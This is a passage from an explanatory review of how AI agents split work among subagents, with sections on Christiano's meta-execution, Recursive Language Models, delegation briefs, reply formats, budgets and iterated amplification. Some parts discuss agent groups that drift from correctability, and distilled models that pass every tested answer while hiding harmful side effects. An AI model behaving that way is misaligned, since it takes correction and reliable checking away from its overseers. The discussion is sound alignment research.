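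Splitting lowers complexity when many different questions lead to the same sub-question. "When did [a] happen?" could come up while someone is working out whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Christiano assumes that half the time the person generates a random query by starting to answer another one and picking one of its N sub-questions. A sub-question Q′ is then at least this likely:

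µ(Q′) ≥ (total µ of all the questions that lead to Q′) / 2N

If N is 16, the sub-question is simpler than its parent whenever that parent accounts for less than 1/32 of the total. This means the sub-question must leave out about 5 bits of information about where it came from. If a reader can guess the parent from the sub-question, the sub-question isn't guaranteed to be simpler. By this argument, the leader should hide the purpose of the work as well as most of the data.

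Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition of complexity and hoped for a better one. Christiano also shares the worry that a group of well-meaning agents may not itself be well-meaning. Suppose one agent asks "What does the user want?" and another asks what behaviour would be best according to the reply. Each question is harmless alone, but together they produce a system that optimises for its own, possibly wrong, estimate of what the user wants, whereas a cooperative assistant would remain open to correction. Even someone with good intentions therefore has to know which ways of splitting a task are dangerous. Christiano later added that meta-execution alone can't achieve security amplification, but still considered the basic approach plausible.

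### Knowledge that comes only with the whole sentence

Wei Dai, who commented at length on Christiano's proposals, objected that agents restricted in this way may be unable to use what they know. A translator who has read French and English for decades can translate a French sentence into good English but can't explain how. The translator has to see the whole sentence to use this skill, so if each agent sees only one or two words, no agent in the tree can use it.

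Christiano accepted that translations will get worse if no one reads whole sentences, and that after enough rounds the agent may know no French at all and only be able to recommend a dictionary. He calls such an agent an "impoverished overseer", which can respond only to the billion most common queries. On this view, the loss is acceptable if enough of these agents working together could still become arbitrarily capable, a property Christiano calls universality. The group could then make up for lost skills by learning to use outside resources, including human translators. Christiano thought that if amplification worked, there was about an even chance that it would rest on a small core of reasoning that people understood explicitly, rather than a messy one learned from humans.

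In later discussion, Christiano sketched how agents might translate without a dictionary for whole sentences. They would divide a sentence in two in every possible way, list plausible meanings for each half, and ask which combinations made sense. Dai replied that this replaces translation with linguistics. Machine learning can learn to translate from pairs of sentences, but it might be unable to learn explicit linguistic reasoning. In that case, a system built this way would perform worse than ordinary ones. Christiano agreed that iterated amplification has this limit in general.

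Dai was more worried about corrigibility, which in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* roughly means being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. The post uses translation as an analogy. People may recognise helpful behaviour much as they recognise good French, by taking in the whole situation. If so, cutting situations into safe pieces would remove the judgement that the design is supposed to preserve. Christiano's reply about outside resources is weaker here, because a group that has to look up how to be helpful must already be able to judge which advice to trust.

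Saunders concluded that people should be careful about which version their evidence supports. Developers could build some form of high-bandwidth oversight straight away, and it benefits from human common sense, but one corrupted agent can corrupt others. Christiano thought low-bandwidth oversight could stay secure as systems became more capable, but it requires designers to work out beforehand how to split tasks into tiny pieces and what counts as corrigible. Saunders became more nervous about the whole approach after realising that Christiano's optimism applied to the low-bandwidth version.

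### Recursive Language Models

Current systems hide data mainly to save space. In the Recursive Language Models of Zhang and colleagues, the leader can work on a text of ten million tokens while reading very little of it. The system works as follows:

1. It stores the user's whole prompt as a variable in a programming session.
2. It gives the root leader the length of the prompt, a short passage from its beginning, and instructions for getting at the rest.
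3. The leader writes code. The system runs it and shows the leader a shortened version of whatever the code prints.
4. The code can cut out any slice of the prompt, send it to a subagent with a question, and store the reply in another variable.
5. When the code puts something in a variable named Final, the system returns that as the answer.

Given a million characters of documents, the leader might write a loop that cuts the text into ten pieces and asks the same question about each, followed by one more call that combines the ten answers. It can write this code after seeing only the opening lines of the text.

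Zhang and colleagues call this procedure Algorithm 1 and compare it with Algorithm 2, a more familiar design that also has subagents and can run code.

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| User's prompt | Stays in a variable | Goes into the leader's context window at the start |
| Calls to subagents | Made by code, for example inside a loop | Written out by the leader as separate actions |
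| Final answer | A variable of any length | Text the leader writes, so it has to fit in the window |
| When the window fills up | Happens slowly, since only shortened outputs go in | The system summarises earlier material and loses detail |

Calling subagents from code helps most when there are many calls. A list of 1,000 entries contains 499,500 pairs. A leader that wrote a separate request for each pair would quickly run out of space, but a loop of a few lines can cover them all. To test how much the prompt's location matters, Zhang and colleagues also tried an agent that could call subagents from code but had the whole prompt in its context window. It scored 28.4 on OOLONG-Pairs, the pair-comparison task, about half the score of the recursive system with one layer of subagents.

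The following results are for GPT-5 as the root leader and the smaller GPT-5-mini as its subagents. At depth 0, the prompt is in a variable but there are no subagents. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about collections of code. BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers are spread across several documents out of 1,000. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results.

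| | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 reading directly | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, most of the improvement comes from moving the text out of the context window. Ordinary coding agents also benefit from this. Claude Code scored 0 on BrowseComp-Plus with the documents in its prompt and 84.0 with them in a file. On OOLONG, however, the version without subagents did worse than GPT-5 reading the text directly, while the version with subagents did better. Classifying OOLONG's entries requires understanding them, and a leader that can't hand them to subagents has to fall back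 on workarounds such as searching for keywords.

A depth-1 run on BrowseComp-Plus cost $0.99 on average, while reading all the documents with GPT-5-mini would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75. Some runs are very expensive, however, when the leader struggles to find an answer and keeps going.

None of this provides the security Christiano wanted. The prompt in these experiments tells the leader that a subagent can take about 500,000 characters at a time. Even at one bit per character, that is 5,000 times the 100 bits Christiano considered unsafe. The root leader is better protected, but it can still print and read parts of the text, and it reads replies from subagents that have seen the rest.

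### When deeper trees do worse

At depth 1, a subagent is an ordinary call to a model, which reads its slice and answers. At greater depths, the leader can choose between two functions. One gives the subagent the slice to read directly. The other starts a subagent with its own programming session, where the slice is again stored as a variable and the subagent sees only the slice's length and beginning. The instructions recommend the second function for slices that need to be split further.

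GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose steadily with depth, but its CodeQA score fell from 66.0 at depth 2 to 58.0 at depth 3. All the CodeQA scores are even numbers, which would fit a set of 50 questions, so the fall may be only four questions. OOLONG-Pairs has just 20 queries, so the rise there is uncertain too. Qwen3-Coder had larger drops between depth 1 and depth 3, from 56.0 to 44.0 on CodeQA and from 48.0 to 32.0 on OOLONG, although its BrowseComp-Plus score rose from 44.7 to 68.7. Zhang and colleagues blame the drops on syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder often writes code that doesn't run, and its subagents make the same mistakes when they write code too.

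In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of the study with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The two tests were OOLONG and S-NIAH, in which the model must find a single phrase or number hidden in a long text.

| | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| DeepSeek v3.2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
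| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Depth 2 never beat depth 1 and took much longer. On S-NIAH, DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds alone, 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. In one failure, the question asked for the "special magic numbers" mentioned in the text, and DeepSeek at depth 2 replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. The question may have reached a subagent without the text, though Wang attributes the failure more generally to the model losing touch with its context.

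Each of Wang's scores comes from one run of 20 questions, so Kimi's drop from 60.0 to 55.0 is a difference of about one question. DeepSeek scored 0.0 on OOLONG because it found the answers but wrote long explanations where the test required a short reply, so its jump to 42.1 is weak evidence that it read better. The OOLONG texts were also at most 65,536 tokens long, and hiding text helps least when the text fits in the context window. The slowdown and the losses on S-NIAH are more convincing, and they support leaving short, simple tasks to a single agent.

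The instructions to the leader also affect how well it delegates. Without an added warning to put more text into each call, Qwen3-Coder would make thousands of calls for basic tasks. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 long problems made up of steps that depend on each other. It solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% as a recursive system, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. With hints on how to divide the work, the overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%.

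Those hints were instructions for the leader to copy each sub-question word for word, insert the checked results that the sub-question depends on, and remember that a subagent sees nothing else. They also included an instruction to leave all solving to subagents, so the improvement can't be attributed to the wording of the messages alone. Giving GPT-5.2 similar hints without the recursive system lowered its score to 28.6%.

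### Writing the brief

A leader can pass a subagent a slice of text with one line of code, but the task itself has to be put into words. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent writes a brief for each subagent. Developers instruct it to include an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and the boundaries of the task.

Anthropic arrived at this list after trying shorter briefs. A lead agent would send several subagents a brief like "research the semiconductor shortage". One looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others investigated the same 2025 supply chains. Each reading of the brief was reasonable, but the lead agent hadn't divided up the work. It also couldn't correct this, because in that system the lead agent can't steer subagents while they work and has to wait for the group to finish.

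A brief also has to say how much effort the task deserves, because agents judge this badly. Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. Anthropic now gives the lead agent rules of thumb: one subagent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

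More recent systems include much more in the brief. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), agents turn mathematics into proofs that a computer can check. The leader chooses each subagent's role, instructions, background notes, files and model. The notes can include a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples, or a memo from an earlier agent that searched the library of existing proofs. These notes save the subagent from repeating a search or trying to prove a false statement. The subagent can't find these things out by asking, because it has no access to the leader's conversation.

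Some of this background can stay hidden until the subagent needs it. In *Harness as a Language* (2026), the leader passes down the full record of earlier work inside a wrapper. If the subagent prints the wrapper, it sees only the last part of the record, but its code can unwrap all of it. The leader also copies the original instructions in full and adds a summary of what has been done and what remains.

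More background is not necessarily better. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of brief on 50 questions from GAIA, a test of research and tool use, with the same subagent model and tools. Subagents reached 86% accuracy with only an instruction, 84% with the leader's entire history added, and 96% with relevant history selected by the leader. The paper's breakdown by difficulty doesn't quite match these totals, since it implies 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, or 84%, 84% and 92%. On either set of figures, adding the entire history was no better than sending the instruction alone, while adding selected history gained about four or five correct answers. The sample is small, but the result fits what is known about context rot.

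This advice conflicts with Christiano's argument for security amplification, which depends on the original question being hard for subagents to guess. A subagent given well-chosen background knows what the work is for and can easily infer the question. Developers of research and coding agents have so far chosen to keep subagents better informed.

### Details that the leader adds

A longer brief also gives the leader more chances to make mistakes. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) measured this with questions that are easy to divide, such as the release years of five titles or the economic growth of four countries. It compared a single agent that searched the web itself with a leader that had no web access and had to send each item to a subagent that could search. The leader and subagents used the same model, one of four released in 2025.

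On facts from before the models' training data ended, the single agent and the delegating system both averaged 77% accuracy. On newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the delegating system 66%. The effect of delegation varied a lot between models. With delegation, GPT-5 fell from 91% to 60% on new books, while a small Qwen model did better in six of eight comparisons.

One cause was that leaders added details the user hadn't given. When the user asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of the Lord Huron song with the same name. The subagent replied 2015, which was correct for the song. In another case, the leader described the novel *The Calamity Club* as a film. The subagent saw the 2026 book three times in its search results but guessed 1913, and the leader passed that on as the answer.

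GPT-5's additions were useful for older books. When it had to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time. For new books this fell to 6%, because it guessed from similar titles it had memorized. A single agent can make the same wrong guess in a search query, but it still has the user's own words when it reads the results, while a subagent has only the leader's version.

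Forbidding leaders to add anything would also rule out helpful additions. Stojanovska and colleagues describe a case where the leader named the author of a book called *Sebring*, which helped the subagent find the right book. They didn't test such a ban, but they did try two other changes to the instructions, one against repeated searches and one asking subagents to report pages they couldn't open. The first had little effect, and the second helped GPT-5 somewhat but made another model less accurate.

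A leader could instead send the user's wording along with its own. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the template for a brief has space for the original question, the assigned task, the tools and the remaining budget. A subagent that finds the task unworkable can also ask the leader to revise it. Including the original question might have helped with the books, because the prompt listed five titles and asked for their release years. A subagent looking for *The Night We Met* would have seen four other book titles, a fairly strong hint that the user didn't mean the song.

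## What a subagent returns and when the work stops

The subagent that looked up the wrong *The Night We Met* replied with only the year 2015, so the leader couldn't tell from the reply that the year belonged to a song and not a novel. A reply's contents limit what the leader can check, and the rules for replying determine whether the whole tree ever finishes.

### Frames on a stack

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, the system keeps a stack of texts called frames, one for each agent that has started but not yet replied. The model reads only the top frame and writes until it produces either a call or a return.

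- Call: the system pauses the current frame and puts a new one on top, which contains only the subtask.
- Return: the system deletes the top frame and adds its answer to the end of the frame below, which becomes active again.

When only the root leader's frame is left, a return ends the whole computation and the answer goes to the user.

The trace below simplifies an example from *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). That paper studies this call-and-return design, not Zhang and colleagues' system. The task is to evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result.

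| Step | The active agent | Frames afterwards, root first |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | Starts | add(square(double(2)), 1) |
| 1 | Calls square(double(2)) | root; square(double(2)) |
| 2 | Calls double(2) | root; square(double(2)); double(2) |
| 3 | Returns 4 | root; square(double(2)) with 4 added |
| 4 | Returns 6, the last digit of 16 | root with 6 added |
| 5 | Returns 7 | None; 7 is the final answer |

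After step 4, the root frame holds its original expression and the number 6. It has no record that another agent doubled 2 or that someone shortened 16 to 6. In the basic version, the parent doesn't keep the wording of the question it asked. One variant keeps the question next to the answer, and another shows the root problem to every subagent.

### How much context recursion saves

The frames together can become very long, but the model only ever has to read one of them. Let S be the length of the longest frame, with S at least as long as the input. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proves that

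TIME(2^O(S)) ⊆ RM(O(S))

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S. The right side is the set that recursive models can solve with frames of length proportional to S and no limit on depth. So a computation of T steps needs frames that hold the input plus about log T extra tokens. A model that writes all its reasoning into one text of length S can solve only problems that take up to roughly S² steps. Ignoring constants, 1,000 tokens would allow such a model about a million steps, while frames of 1,000 tokens would allow a recursive model about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with 302 digits.

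The saving comes from the same idea as the weak HCH proof, in which each question contains only a step number and a tape position. But this approach takes more time, because the stack may have to be as deep as the computation is long and agents keep asking for answers that others have already worked out. Tracing back just 20 steps with the weak HCH method would take tens of millions of calls unless the system saved and reused answers.

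The proof also requires that the recursion depth not be fixed in advance. With a fixed maximum, recursive models can solve only the problems in SPACE(S), which are those a computer can solve with memory proportional to S. A single agent can solve the same problems by summarising its work now and then and keeping only the summary. More elaborate software around the model doesn't raise either limit.

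Coding tools that cap recursion at a few levels therefore gain nothing from this theorem. They may still gain from their agents' ability to write notes to disk and read them later, which the formal model leaves out. Recursion also doesn't help with finding one fact in a long document, because some agent still has to read the passage that contains it.

The first of the paper's two experiments on recursion uses logic puzzles in which a model must decide whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, to fill in one true-or-false value per call and try the opposite value if the first one failed. It solved 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, which had more conditions than any it had trained on. The best of four larger models scored 52.9% on hard puzzles, where guessing gives 50%. This comparison favours the recursive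 model, since the larger ones had no training on these puzzles.

In the second, fairer experiment, the researchers trained the same tiny network in three ways to decide whether a player can force a win in Go on a 4 × 4 board. An exact solver supplied the reasoning. One version wrote all the reasoning into a single text. Another, called PENCIL, could erase finished reasoning and keep summaries. The third called subagents, each of which returned only "Win" or "Lose".

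| | Single text | PENCIL | Recursive |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Reproduced the solver's reasoning | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Same, on longer searches than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Gave the right result | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Gave the right result with a valid proof | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Most tokens visible at once | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

The recursive model never had to read more than 54 tokens at a time. But the solver had already divided the problem, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can find such a division by itself. The single-text model gave the right result about 15 percentage points more often than it gave a valid proof, and a leader that saw only "Win" couldn't tell which right results lacked one.

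### Learning from one frame at a time

Yang and colleagues tested whether a model also learns better when it sees only the active frame. They trained two copies of a small network on expressions like the one in the stack trace. One copy read the full record of calls and returns, and the other read only the active frame.

On new expressions of the same kind, the frame-only model needed fewer examples, but the full-record model caught up. A model that reads the full record can work out which frame is active by matching calls with returns. Yang and colleagues prove that this requires only a constant factor more parameters.

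The two models separated when the computations became longer than those in training.

| Length relative to the training limit | Frame only | Full record |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Since every answer is a single digit, guessing would be right about 10% of the time. To find out what the full-record model had learned, Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. One shortcut was a value returned deep inside the computation that always equalled the final answer during training, but not afterwards. The full-record model gave that value as its answer 92.7% of the time and was right 7.0% of the time. The frame-only model, which couldn't see the value, was right 87.3% of the time.

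The explanation assumes that training picks the shortest rule that fits the examples. Suppose that rule reads the full record, and every fitting rule that reads only the frame is longer. If the shortest rule gave the same answers when shown only the frame, it would also be a fitting frame-only rule, which contradicts the assumption that all such rules are longer. So the model must answer at least one training subtask correctly when shown the full record but differently when shown only the frame.

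This argument for narrow messages doesn't depend on Christiano's worries about attacks, but it applies only where the right answer depends on the subtask alone. That is true of double(2), but the right year for *The Night We Met* depended on what the user was asking about. The frame-only model also did worse on the longest computations, where some frames were longer than any in training.

### What to put in the reply

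A one-word reply is enough in Go because the parent's only question is whether a move wins. Most subagents today do work that is harder to reduce to a word. *Subagents 入門* (Jasper, 2026) relays an example from Anthropic's course on subagents, in which someone asks which service in an unfamiliar program handles refunds. A single agent might have to read 15 files and follow several layers of function calls, all of which would stay in its context. A subagent could do the reading instead and send back any of the following.

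| Reply | Example | What the leader can check | Cost in context |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Bare answer | "The billing service" | Whether it is the right kind of answer | A few tokens |
| Summary | Two paragraphs on how a refund request travels | Whether the account is consistent and fits what the leader knows | Hundreds of tokens, or a few thousand |
| Structured object | Separate fields for service, file and status | Whether any field is missing or the status reports a failure; ordinary code can do this | Tens of tokens, plus instructions on the format |
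| Answer with evidence | The service, with the line of code that issues the refund | Whether that line exists and does what the subagent claims | The quotation, plus whatever the leader opens to check it |
| Answer with confidence | "The billing service, 70% sure" | Nothing directly, but the leader can decide whether to ask again | A few tokens |
| Pointer to the full record | The path of a saved transcript | Everything the subagent read and did | A few tokens until someone opens it |

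In Claude Code, a subagent normally returns a summary, as Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes. Kno2gether, which publishes guides to such tools, says a subagent can also return an object whose format the software has checked. In either case, the leader agent doesn't receive the subagent's intermediate work.

deepagent sdk's *Subagents Are Context Compression Functions, Not Team Members* cites figures from Anthropic that a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens to explore and then return only 1,000 to 2,000. At that rate, ten subagents would return at most 20,000 tokens, which fits easily in GPT-5's context window of 272,000. If each had used 50,000 tokens to explore, their full records would total 500,000 and wouldn't fit.

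In a deeper tree, each level compresses the material again. Suppose five subagents each condense 50,000 tokens into 2,000, and their leader condenses the resulting 10,000 into 2,000 for the root leader. The root leader then has a 2,000-token summary of 250,000 tokens of work. Teaching slides from UT Austin warn that source links, qualifiers and open questions disappear first, and that a summary of a summary may contain only the conclusion. A leader needs those missing details to judge how far to trust the conclusion. The slides recommend saving the evidence in a file and passing on its path, so that each agent reads the original.

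A structured reply makes some omissions visible. If the format has a field for problems, the leader can at least see from an empty field that the subagent reported none, but it can't be sure of this from a summary that doesn't mention problems. Anthropic's course recommends both a fixed output format and a report of obstacles, according to Jasper. The format can't guarantee that the contents are true, because a subagent that has found the wrong service can still fill in every field in the correct format.

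A subagent can easily say how confident it is, but a leader can rely on "70% sure" only if such answers turn out right about 70% of the time, and it can't learn that from one reply. Evidence is more useful because the leader can open one file and check it. However, a subagent that misunderstood the program may have quoted a line that seems relevant and missed the one that matters.

The pointer to a full record is often more useful to the overseer than to the leader. In Agent Workspace, an unofficial specification for a coding agent, each subagent returns a summary of at most 500 tokens, a status, a token count and the path of the saved conversation. The leader is instructed not to open that conversation. This is a sensible default because reading every record would use up the context that delegation saved. But a leader that may never open one has to judge the work by the summary even when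 something looks wrong. For the refund question, an answer with one file path and one line of code is probably the best balance between detail and length.

### Budgets, depth caps and calls that never return

The stack rules don't force an agent to return. If a subagent works forever, or passes its question unchanged to another subagent that does the same, every frame below it stays paused. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* treats the result as undefined. The basic model has no error message that would let the parent continue, so the researchers limited the number of iterations in their experiments.

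Meta-execution limits the work by giving the first agent a budget, such as 10⁹ operations. Opening or sending a message uses one operation. When an agent asks a question, it must give the recipient part of its remaining budget, and the recipient may return what it doesn't use. An agent that runs out must reply immediately.

For example, a leader with 100 operations uses one to open a pointer, which leaves 99. It then sends a subagent a question and 30 operations. Sending the message uses one more, so the leader has 68 left. The subagent uses 12 and returns its answer with the other 18, which brings the leader back to 86.

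No agent can create operations, so the whole tree performs at most 10⁹ of them. Each time agents forward the same question, they use up one operation, so eventually one of them has none left and must reply. This rules out the endless chain that is possible in HCH. The budget doesn't cover the thinking an agent does between operations, though, so an implementation would also need a limit on time or tokens.

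A leader that asks one question at a time can give each subagent a large budget of operations, because unused operations can be returned. If it instead starts ten subagents at once, it has to divide its budget before it knows which subtask is hard, so some subagents may run out while others have many operations left.

A subagent that has run out of budget can reply with an error message that explains why and asks for more. The leader has to recognise the reply as an error, which is easier when the reply has a separate status field. It can then grant more budget, reword the question, or do without the answer. The statuses in Agent Workspace are "completed", "timeout" and "aborted". "Completed" means only that the subagent stopped by itself.

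Coding tools also limit depth. Claude Code version 2.1.172 introduced nested subagents "up to 5 levels deep", according to the release note reported by Kno2gether. It's unclear from the note whether the main conversation counts as a level. The default limit in Anthropic's documentation is three layers, not counting the main conversation. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, enforces its limit by giving agents at the maximum depth no command for starting others, so they have to do the work themselves or report that they can't.

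A depth cap stops endless forwarding but does little to limit the total work. OpenClaw by default also allows each agent five active subagents at a time. A tree with five levels below the root could therefore still have 3,905 active subagents, and each could start new ones as the old ones finished. A shared budget limits the total directly and lets a leader use a deep, narrow tree for one task and a shallow, wide one for another.

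Real systems also differ from the stack model in that a leader doesn't always pause while a subagent works. In Claude Code, a subagent runs in the background by default. According to Anthropic, the leader's tool call immediately returns the status "async_launched", which only confirms that work has started, and the report arrives in a later turn. If the leader needs the report for its next action, it waits, and the call returns "completed" instead.

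This makes it harder for the root leader to decide when to stop. On a stack, the root can't finish while a subagent is still working, but with background subagents it has to decide whether to wait for the remaining reports or answer without them. The root and its subagents may use the same instruction to return an answer, but only a subagent's answer goes to a leader, which can question a poor reply or ask another agent. Once the root has replied (or, in Recursive Language Models, filled the variable named Final), there is no agent above it to do that.

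### Folding subagents back into one agent

Subagents' replies leave things out, so one way to lose less information is to have fewer replies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Building agents* advised companies to consider merging some of their subagents back into the main agent. The advice is aimed at companies where each team has built its own subagent, so the system mirrors the organisation chart. Developers then have to decide what the agents should tell each other, and details often get lost.

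The suggested replacement is a single agent with short descriptions of its tools and "skills", which are packaged instructions for particular kinds of work. The agent loads the full text of a skill only when needed. Its context is therefore smaller than it would be with one huge prompt, and it still includes the results of earlier tasks. Anthropic reports that in several comparisons at companies, this design often produced better results than a single large prompt or a group of subagents, often at lower cost and with less delay.

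One unnamed company in the article had about a dozen specialist subagents behind a customer-facing agent and found it hard to give customers a consistent experience. Another measured roughly twice the speed with a single agent. These cases show that subagents can make a working product slower and less consistent, which a developer might not expect from testing each subagent alone. They don't show how common the problem is, because Anthropic chose which customers to describe and doesn't say how many others it looked at. The speedup figure also doesn't measure whether the answers improved. Because the article doesn't describe the tasks, models and prompts, a reader can't tell how much of any gain came from removing subagents and how much from rewriting the instructions at the same time.

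KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) points out that Anthropic's article also promotes the company's own migration tools, whose usefulness nobody has independently shown. On the other hand, customers who follow the article's advice will often pay Anthropic less for tokens. The experiments by Lyu and colleagues are better evidence for the same conclusion, though only in coding, because they compared single agents and teams on the same tasks at equal cost.

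Folding in a subagent can also introduce errors. KIberblick describes a customer support agent that became faster after the change but started answering a question about a delivery date itself, where the old system would have checked with the shipping specialist. The separate subagent had forced a lookup that the single agent could skip. An average score might hide such a failure, so Anthropic recommends folding in one subagent at a time and checking which tasks change from right to wrong. About ten test tasks with known good results are enough to start. Developers should run each task several times, because in one example a failure appeared in only one of two runs.

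The best candidates for folding are subagents that wait for each other's results, work on the same data, or usually get called together. Anthropic still recommends subagents when a single agent's context becomes so full that its performance measurably drops, when tasks can run in parallel and their intermediate work can be discarded, or when one agent has trouble choosing among its tools or faces conflicting instructions. Its own research system fits the second case, since a search for one company's board members rarely depends on the search for another's. A reviewer is also a good candidate for a separate agent because it can judge the finished work without having read the arguments that led to it.

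## Iterated amplification: training a model on its own question tree

Developers can rewrite a main agent's instructions so that it does a subagent's work itself. Iterated amplification, which Christiano proposed, does this through training. A single model learns to produce the answers that a small tree of agents produced together, and it then serves as each subagent in the next tree.

### The loop

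Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy also gets 15 minutes, but its answer arrives immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If each copy has 100 copies of its own, 10,101 people work on the question.

Training replaces the copies with a model. Write H for the human, Aₙ for the model after n rounds, and Amp(Aₙ) for H answering questions with the help of many calls to Aₙ. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls Amp the amplification operator. Each round has two steps:

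1. Amplification: H answers many questions with the help of Aₙ, which produces a set of questions with answers.
2. Distillation: developers train Aₙ₊₁ to give the same answers as Amp(Aₙ) when it sees only the questions.

The loop then repeats with Aₙ₊₁ in place of Aₙ. The first model, A₀, gives no useful answers, so A₁ learns to answer as H would alone. A₂ learns from H with assistants like H, and A₃ learns from H with assistants who have their own assistants. If H makes 100 calls per question and every step works perfectly, A₆ answers like a tree of about ten billion people. Developers never have to run that tree, because H only works with one level of subagents at a time.

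The loop stops changing when it reaches a model M that answers exactly as H does with M's help:

M = Amp(M)

This is the definition of HCH with M in place of the copies of the human, so the loop would approach HCH if every step were perfect. Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) distinguishes this from using a predictor to estimate what HCH would say. In the version that someone could build, a predictor P predicts what the human would say after consulting P's earlier predictions. Christiano expects this version's predictions to be worse, but it needs only examples of a real person working with a real model. Another version replaces imitation with reward, so the model is trained to get the highest rating from a human who can consult it while judging.

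### What has to hold in each round

The human has to split questions in a way that improves the answers, but Christiano and colleagues require only a small improvement. If ten agents working together do 10% better than one, their answers are still worth learning from, however inefficient the teamwork. The agents also don't have to work in parallel, and they have no careers or rivalries to manage.

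Distillation has to keep the behaviour that H intended. This is harder to check, because developers compare only answers, and a model could match H's answers on every tested question while differing in untested ways. The critic Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Running the program shows whether it solves the cube, but not whether it also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would rule out such hidden behaviour, but Yudkowsky thinks that only a dangerously powerful system could imitate a person that well.

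Christiano agreed that the method can't rely on perfect imitation. He would add two other safeguards. A more capable overseer, with some view of the model's internal workings, would look for harmful side effects, and separate training would target the model's worst possible failures. He said both are hard problems, so the loop isn't a complete alignment method by itself.

Each round also has to add capability. Yudkowsky illustrates how this could fail with a network that plays Go a little better the longer it runs. Developers train a second network to reach in one step the state that the first reaches after 100, then run the second for longer, and repeat the process. If the original network's play stops improving after a while, the loop stalls, and nothing in the loop would reveal this because no step checks who won. Systems such as AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by a similar loop,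 do check who won. Christiano and colleagues describe this as the main difference from their method, in which the only standard for a good answer is how H chooses to split questions and combine the replies. Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting H think for as long as H likes, but he expects people would eventually reach good enough answers that way.

A reader, cousin_it, asked how much a ten-level tree of people could do if each person had a day to think and could make ten queries. Christiano guessed that it could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if messages could contain pointers. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion people, who together do about three million years of thinking. The reader wasn't persuaded, because a day isn't long enough for anyone to become fluent in calculus.

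The same reader pointed out that the equation M = Amp(M) may have several solutions. Suppose some text U is so persuasive that anyone who reads it replies with U. A model that answers every question with U then satisfies the equation, because H consults it, reads U and replies U. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't unique unless questions get smaller as they pass down the tree, and said that designers would have to do specific work to rule out a bad solution. Starting from an untrained model probably helps, because the first answers come from H alone. But if a later model happened to produce something like U, the training loop would preserve it.

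### The first experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop in 2018 on five small problems with exact answers. In each, a neural network read a set of facts and answered questions about them. A short algorithm written by the researchers took the human's place and split the questions into subquestions.

| Task | Facts | Question | How the algorithm splits it | Calls to the algorithm |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
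| Permutation powering | A rule for shuffling 64 items | Where is item x after k shuffles? | Ask about half as many shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | 64 definitions, many of which refer to other variables | What is the value of x? | Look up the definition of x and ask for the values it mentions | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | A value for each string of six bits | What do the values add up to for strings matching 0\*\*1\*\*? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
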